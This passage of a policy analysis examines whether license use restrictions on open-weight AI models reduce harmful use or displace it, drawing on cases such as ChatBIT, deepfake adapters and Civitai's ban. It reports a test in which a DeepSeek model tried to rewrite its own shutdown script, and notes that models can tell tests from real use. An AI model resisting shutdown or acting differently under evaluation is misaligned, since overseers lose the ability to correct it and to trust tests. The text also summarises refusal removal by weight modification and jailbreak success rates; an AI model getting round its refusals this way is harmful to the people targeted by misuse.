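Developers can also tighten their safety rules without changing a license. DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3, 2026 that keeps the MIT license but requires separate approval before the company publishes a model's weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that is weaker than an existing open-weight model in an area can be released under standard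 procedures. A stronger one needs approval from an ethics committee and extra testing without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. If the policy works as described, DeepSeek will keep its most dangerous models closed and release the rest under the same MIT license.

### What happens when someone modifies a model

People who download a model can change its weights, which can remove most of its trained refusals without making it noticeably less capable. Fasano and colleagues did this to GLM-5.3 as an experiment. By Vonk's account, the original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the modified copy refused 2% to 12% and answered science questions just as well. The computing power cost about $4,400. Other people had published modified copies within days of the model's release.

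GLM-5.3's custom terms did not keep these copies off the internet. Because people can modify any open-weight model, CAISI treats its scores as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse one. Developers also can't repair copies that people already have, so, as Struppek and colleagues point out, a jailbreak that works on published weights will keep working on them indefinitely.

Filtering training data may be a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because removing refusals doesn't teach the model what its developer left out. Further training could still add the missing knowledge, but that takes data and expertise.

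No one has published a count, by model family, of models whose refusals have been removed. A simple count would reveal little about licenses anyway. Qwen had about six times Llama's share of new derivatives in early 2026, so it would have about six times as many such models even if people removed refusals equally often in both families. Researchers would need the share of each family's derivatives that have had refusals removed, and ideally how often those derivatives are downloaded. They would also have to test the models, because a model advertised as uncensored in its name may still refuse requests. Even then, a high share would be ambiguous, since people have more reason to remove refusals from a model that refuses a lot.

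### Ordinary users and malicious users

Ordinary users run a model as the developer shipped it and seldom try to get around its refusals, so the 94% that CAISI measured under jailbreaks overstates the danger of their switching. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious ones. Real use may be more dangerous than these tests suggest, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests can miss dangerous behavior.

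Hijacking may matter more to ordinary users than refusals, because it can harm them even when they ask for nothing dangerous. A business that switched from Llama to DeepSeek R1-0528 in 2025 and let it handle email would have taken a serious risk. If the business had instead switched a year later to GLM-5.2, also released under the MIT license, it would have had a model that withstood every public attack in CAISI's test.

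The company that hosts a model can also affect how safely it behaves. ChinaTechNews describes a test by the research organization Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Many people use large models through a host. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, which is far too many for a home computer. When users switch both model and host, the change in filters may affect their protection more than the change in the model's training.

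The March test can show how much the original difference matters in the formula for displaced harm. As a rough simplification, this calculation assumes that the harm each user does is proportional to how often the model gives harmful responses. That rate is 4.3% for Llama 3 and 43.8% for Qwen, so total harm would rise if more than about 10% of the people who left Llama 3 moved to Qwen (the break-even share, 4.3/43.8). For people leaving Vicuna, the break-even share is about 99%, so switching could hardly increase total harm. Most ordinary users rarely make harmful requests, so the harm at stake for each of them may be small in both cases.

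A determined malicious user can find a jailbreak or download a copy that someone else has modified. If both the old and new models then comply almost every time, the break-even share is close to 100% whatever their licenses. Even people who would misuse a model only if it were easy might spend the 15 minutes it took to jailbreak DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Once a model no longer refuses harmful requests, a malicious user benefits more from its capability than from a permissive license. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 attack the same simulated company network, which took 32 steps to fully compromise. K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. An attacker who switched from K3 to the MIT-licensed GLM-5.2 because of K3's license would have had a less capable model.

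## Whether use restrictions reduce harmful use or move it

The critics' fourth premise is that restricting a model does not reduce harmful use, because people continue it on other models. A license can only move harmful use if it first stops someone from using the restricted model. In the best-documented misuse cases, people kept using the restricted model despite the license.

### How a use restriction could reduce harm

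A use restriction could deter people who fear the consequences of breaking it. The developer could sue them, and a model host could take down a derivative or an application over a breach. Law-abiding companies could also treat the list of forbidden uses as a norm and drop plans that conflict with it.

Whether a use restriction reduces harm or moves it depends on whether the people it blocks switch to another model. Suppose an insurer wants to automate its decisions on claims and finds that a model's license forbids this. Canceling the project would prevent any harm from the system, but building the same system on an Apache-licensed model would not. Lawsuits and takedowns have the same weakness, because the operator of an abusive website can start again with another model or another host.

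Many of the forbidden uses are also crimes. A scammer willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breaching a license, so a ban on fraud should add little to the law's existing deterrence. A license can add more where the conduct is legal. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that the First Amendment may prevent US lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation, while a developer could forbid both if its terms were enforceable.

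McDuff and colleagues (2024) argue that licenses can also restrict uses that the law doesn't yet cover, and that developers can tailor the terms to a particular model's faults. A translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents, and a general law can't easily make that distinction.

### What developers have enforced

As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a use restriction, despite clear evidence of misuse. The cost of suing does not fully explain this, since some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley think the bigger problem is that developers might lose these cases.

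In March 2023, Meta began sending copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted the weights of the first Llama. It gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. The notices were meant to stop unauthorized copying, not forbidden uses of the model.

Companies that run closed services can enforce their terms more easily. OpenAI banned a developer for making a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, which its policies forbade. The developer needed an OpenAI account to run the chatbot, which a downloaded model would not have required.

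Public authorities can act against harmful use without relying on a model's license. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law.

Developers also have trouble detecting breaches. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". Code scanners can detect a restricted model in a project, but they are much less useful for showing what people do with it. Large companies may be able to investigate, but a university group that publishes a model probably can't.

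The same researchers ran a website that generates licenses with use restrictions, and people created 308 licenses with it in 14 months. The most popular clauses forbade deception, lawbreaking and malware. These uses are especially hard to trace, because a scam email usually contains no sign of which model wrote it.

The researchers suggest a public forum for reporting violations, "fingerprints" that identify a model, and watermarks that identify its output. A watermark could connect a fake news story to a model, but not to the person who ran it. They expect that developers without such tools may try to disable a model's abilities in certain areas. This safeguard would work regardless of what the license allowed.

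### Why a lawsuit might fail

Copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, so developers rely mainly on contracts. Henderson and Lemley point out that even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that would recreate copyright by other means. Congress left facts, ideas and procedures free for anyone to copy, and a company that could forbid copying them through its terms of use would gain the control that Congress withheld.

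American courts disagree about how far this principle goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a contract term that banned commercial use of a database, and several other appeals courts have taken a similar approach. But in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website that had sued Google for copying material in breach of the site's terms.

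A federal judge in California went further in 2024, ruling that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" that conflicted with actual copyright law. X had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts on X.

Henderson and Lemley expect these doctrines to affect model terms differently:

| Term | Prospects in US courts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building competing models | Worst | Comes closest to creating a copyright by contract, and limits competition |
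| Noncommercial use only | Mixed | Resembles a promise to pay, which many courts enforce |
| Ban on harmful uses | Best, if the term is specific | Protects interests other than control over copying, such as privacy |

A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and the judge in the X case wrote that copyright law should not override state privacy laws. A narrow, clear restriction would be easier to defend in court than a vague one, and the software research suggests it would also deter fewer cautious companies.

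A developer that won such a case still couldn't control people who got the model from someone else and never agreed to its terms. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI itself ran a page on Hugging Face where people could use one of its models without seeing a link to any terms.

Federal hacking law is unlikely to prohibit removing safeguards from a downloaded model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't break that law merely by misusing their access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that someone who removes the nudity filter from a downloaded image model doesn't break it either.

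Developers also have a reason to avoid testing their license terms in court. They train their models on material from websites, and many of those sites have begun to forbid this in their terms of use. A ruling that strengthened terms of use could leave developers with less training data. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before they enforce bans on harmful uses.

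All of this concerns US law. Henderson and Lemley think specific terms could still be enforceable against someone who agreed to them, especially in courts that follow the Seventh Circuit.

California has tried to back a license term with a statute. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to add hidden markers to AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep that feature working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models if the license can't be enforced. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly.

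### Companies that obey anyway

A restriction can influence a company even if it would fail in court. A company may comply to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts that the law would not enforce. AI researchers often take model terms seriously. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on output from OpenAI's GPT-4. That dispute was about copying a competitor, but researchers might take a ban on surveillance just as seriously.

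This is the most plausible way for a license to reduce harm, but it can also stop useful work. Llama 3.2's policy forbids getting around the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers looking for flaws. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms may discourage honest researchers without stopping anyone malicious. They also think widespread bans on using AI for medical diagnosis could do harm. If a hospital gave up a helpful diagnostic tool because of such a ban, use would fall but patients would be worse off.

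McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, favors very open models with a license "which does not allow unethical usage". If government buyers followed that advice, use restrictions would attract some organizations instead of driving them away.

No one has published a count of companies that dropped a harmful project because of a model's license, or of companies that moved one to another model. The effect on law-abiding companies could therefore be larger than in any of the misuse cases and still go unnoticed.

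### Researchers linked to China's military

In November 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that six researchers in China had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese military's main research academy. They started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Their paper described ChatBIT as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

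Llama 2's use policy forbade military use, and Meta told Reuters that any use by China's military was unauthorized. The restriction evidently didn't deter these researchers. It didn't move them to another model either, though Mistral 7B had been available under the Apache license since September 2023. They published a paper naming the model, which suggests they had little fear of a lawsuit.

Meta had few practical options, because it would have had to sue institutions in China over weights they already held. A few days later, it announced that US national security agencies and their contractors were exempt from its ban on military use of Llama. Before then, the ban could still have influenced American contractors, who had more to lose by ignoring it.

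ChatBIT is a poor example of displacement, because the forbidden use took place on Llama, the restricted model. But the case doesn't show how many other military researchers avoided Llama because of its policy, since those who did would have had no reason to mention it.

### Sexual deepfakes

People who make sexual images of others without consent have also used restricted models on a large scale. Stable Diffusion's license forbids users to harass or disparage people, and Henderson and Lemley read terms like these as banning nonconsensual sexual images.

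Much of this activity relies on "adapters", small files that change what an image model produces, for example by teaching it a particular person's face. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 items they examined on the image-model site Civitai, or 15%, were adapters made to reproduce real people. Some of these people were YouTubers and Instagram users, who may not be able to afford to have the resulting images removed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 downloadable models based on Stable Diffusion and Flux that were intended to produce images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai.

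The counts show that use restrictions failed to prevent a large, public supply of tools for making deepfakes. They don't measure how many people the licenses deterred, or how many adapters of real people were used to make pornography.

If the restrictions had driven many deepfake makers away, they should have favored the Apache-licensed version of Flux after its release in August 2024. Comparing the number of new adapters for each version before and after that date would test this, but the comparison would have to account for image quality and the cheaper hardware that older versions of Stable Diffusion need.

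Model hosts have their own rules, which also depend on enforcement. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that the site did little to stop it. The investigators gave nine leading image-editing models on the site an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same person topless. Seven complied without a jailbreak.

The group also audited Spaces, applications that people run on Hugging Face. Only 3% of those audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced. Of the requests the group monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. About 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

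A host can limit this in ways that a license can't. AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, which suggests that Hugging Face could screen applications before anyone reports them. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a senator asked the company what review it had applied to image-editing tools before they became public. The European Union and the United Kingdom have taken steps to ban apps that undress people, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Such bans would apply to an app regardless of its model's license.

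### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. This is the clearest recorded example of people moving harmful tools in response to a restriction, but the restriction was a host's rule, and the licenses on the underlying models had not changed.

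Users began organizing on the chat service Discord before the ban took effect. They downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, sometimes with a program that copied models in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of these copies by checking Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models.

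By these figures, about one in ten deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. More than that survived, because people were still uploading them and some had kept copies on their own computers.

The copies were also harder to find. They had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A user had to know about a separate website, look up the deleted model there and follow a link. This probably deterred some casual users, but not the committed ones who had organized the move.

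The number of models is also a poor measure of the number of images people made, because the archivists may have saved the most popular models first. For illustration, suppose the 5,000 copies accounted for half of all use before the ban, and half of their users found them again. A quarter of the earlier use would then have continued through Hugging Face, even though only a tenth of the models had moved there. Bengio and colleagues note that harms of this kind are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are is limited, so there is no reliable count of deepfakes to compare before and after the ban.

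The case partly supports the critics. A restriction on one site led people to use another with weaker enforcement, and the ban couldn't remove models people had already downloaded. But the evidence is consistent with a substantial net reduction, because most deleted models did not reappear in the count and those that did were harder to find.

Hugging Face's policy already banned nonconsensual sexual content, though it didn't explicitly ban models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasted the presence of these models with a public call by a group of the company's executives to end nonconsensual deepfake pornography. The models could move because the two hosts had different rules and enforced them differently, which license terms would not explain.

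License terms helped get a model removed in at least one case. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice. The co-founder said that making the model for political purposes breached the terms of separate software it relied on, and that the model also broke Hugging Face's rule against impersonation. The site kept similar models of Joe Biden. A use restriction can give a host a reason to remove a model, but the host decides when to enforce it, and in this case the impersonation rule alone might have been enough.

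### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Citing security analyses by AI companies, Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors and groups linked to governments use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. That finding doesn't show whether a license affected the attackers' choice of model.

If a security agency found that attackers increasingly used cheap open models, that alone would not show that license restrictions had moved harmful use to permissively licensed models. Some of the attackers might be new to AI-assisted attacks, and others might have left closed services because of price, refusals or the risk of losing an account.

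Even a list of the models used in attacks would be hard to interpret. Permissively licensed models from Qwen and DeepSeek are among the most widely used, so they would probably appear in many attacks even if attackers ignored licenses. Investigators would have to compare each model's share of attacks with its share of ordinary use, among models of similar price and ability. Evidence that attackers had switched from a restricted model because of its terms would be stronger.

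### What research on crime displacement suggests

Critics of crime prevention often argue that it only moves crime around, so criminologists have studied this displacement for decades. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of "situational" prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier in a particular setting through measures such as better locks, street lighting and cameras.

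The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a check for one kind of displacement, such as more burglaries in neighboring streets or thieves choosing different targets. Researchers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, called "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell outside the area or type of crime that the measure targeted.

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found any displacement, large or small, not the share of crime that moved. In thirteen of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures still prevented crime overall. In the terms used earlier for carbon emissions, leakage was usually below 100%.

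This is good evidence that harmful use does not always move elsewhere in full. Applying the numbers to AI models is harder, for two reasons with different implications.

It is easier to switch AI models than to move most crimes to a new target. A burglar may know one neighborhood well and have no equally good target nearby, while someone with a suitable computer can download a different model in an afternoon. If a restriction did stop people from using one model, a larger share of them might switch to another than the crime studies found among offenders.

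A license usually doesn't stop people who want to use a model for harm, because a use restriction forbids harmful use without making it technically harder. People who ignore the restriction have no reason to switch to another model, so it would neither move nor stop much harmful use.

Safeguards and takedowns are more like locks than license terms are. Civitai's ban most resembles the measures in the crime studies, since it removed an opportunity in one place and left similar ones elsewhere, and the partial move to Hugging Face fits those studies' results. That move is not evidence about use restrictions in licenses, which did not remove anything.

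Use restrictions may also have a parallel to diffusion of benefits. McDuff and colleagues found that many developers' use restrictions had similar, sometimes almost identical, wording. If companies came to see the same few uses as unacceptable everywhere, they might avoid them even on permissively licensed models. There is evidence that developers copied one another's clauses, but none so far that their users changed their behavior.

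### Security reviews for large hosts

Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 targets a handful of very large companies, whereas most use restrictions try to control millions of anonymous users. Model services whose corporate groups exceed $10 billion in revenue must pass Z.ai's "security review" before they can use the model or a derivative commercially. Z.ai may decide, within reason, what the review covers.

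There is a plausible safety case for reviewing large hosts before they offer GLM-5.3. A large host can filter requests and close abusive accounts, which Z.ai can't do for downloaded copies, and a review could check for these protections. They matter because simple techniques often got past the model's built-in refusals in tests.

The clause also avoids some of the problems that make ordinary use restrictions hard to enforce. Z.ai can easily find out whether a giant cloud company sells access to its model. The company would deal with Z.ai directly, so it could hardly deny knowing the terms, and it has money and a reputation to lose. Even if a court might refuse to enforce the license, many companies would probably rather complete a review than be the first to challenge it in court.

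The threshold is harder to explain on safety grounds because it depends on the revenue of a whole corporate group, not on how many people use GLM-5.3 through the group's service or how dangerous their requests are. A small host therefore needs no review even if it has no filters, but a cloud company with a large security team does. The clause also doesn't require hosts to keep any particular safeguard after they pass the review.

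The threshold makes more sense as a way to manage competition. The largest cloud companies could sell GLM-5.3 to their existing customers and take business from Z.ai's own service. A review gives Z.ai a chance to delay them or negotiate. In 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax also introduced openly commercial terms that require some businesses to reach agreements with them.

Brand and Lambert also point out that the English license doesn't define "affiliates", although the Chinese version uses a term defined in Chinese law. A small host with a very large investor might not know whether it needs a review. Brand and Lambert expect this kind of doubt to discourage adoption, especially when companies have many other models to choose from.

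The two explanations are compatible, since Z.ai may want both safer hosting and more control over its competitors. The clause itself does not demand a fee or a share of revenue, and Z.ai decided to delay releasing the weights for further safety work, which are both some evidence for the safety explanation. That explanation would be much stronger if Z.ai published its criteria, applied them to smaller hosts and approved those that met them without a commercial deal. The commercial explanation would be much stronger if Z.ai approved only companies that agreed to share revenue.

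The clause could also move some users to hosts with fewer safeguards, a possibility missing from the critics' argument. Suppose a large cloud company refuses the review and doesn't offer GLM-5.3. Some of its customers may choose another model it offers and keep its filters. Others may get GLM-5.3 from a small host that needs no review and has no filters. They would be using the same model under the same license, but with less protection than the large host could have provided.
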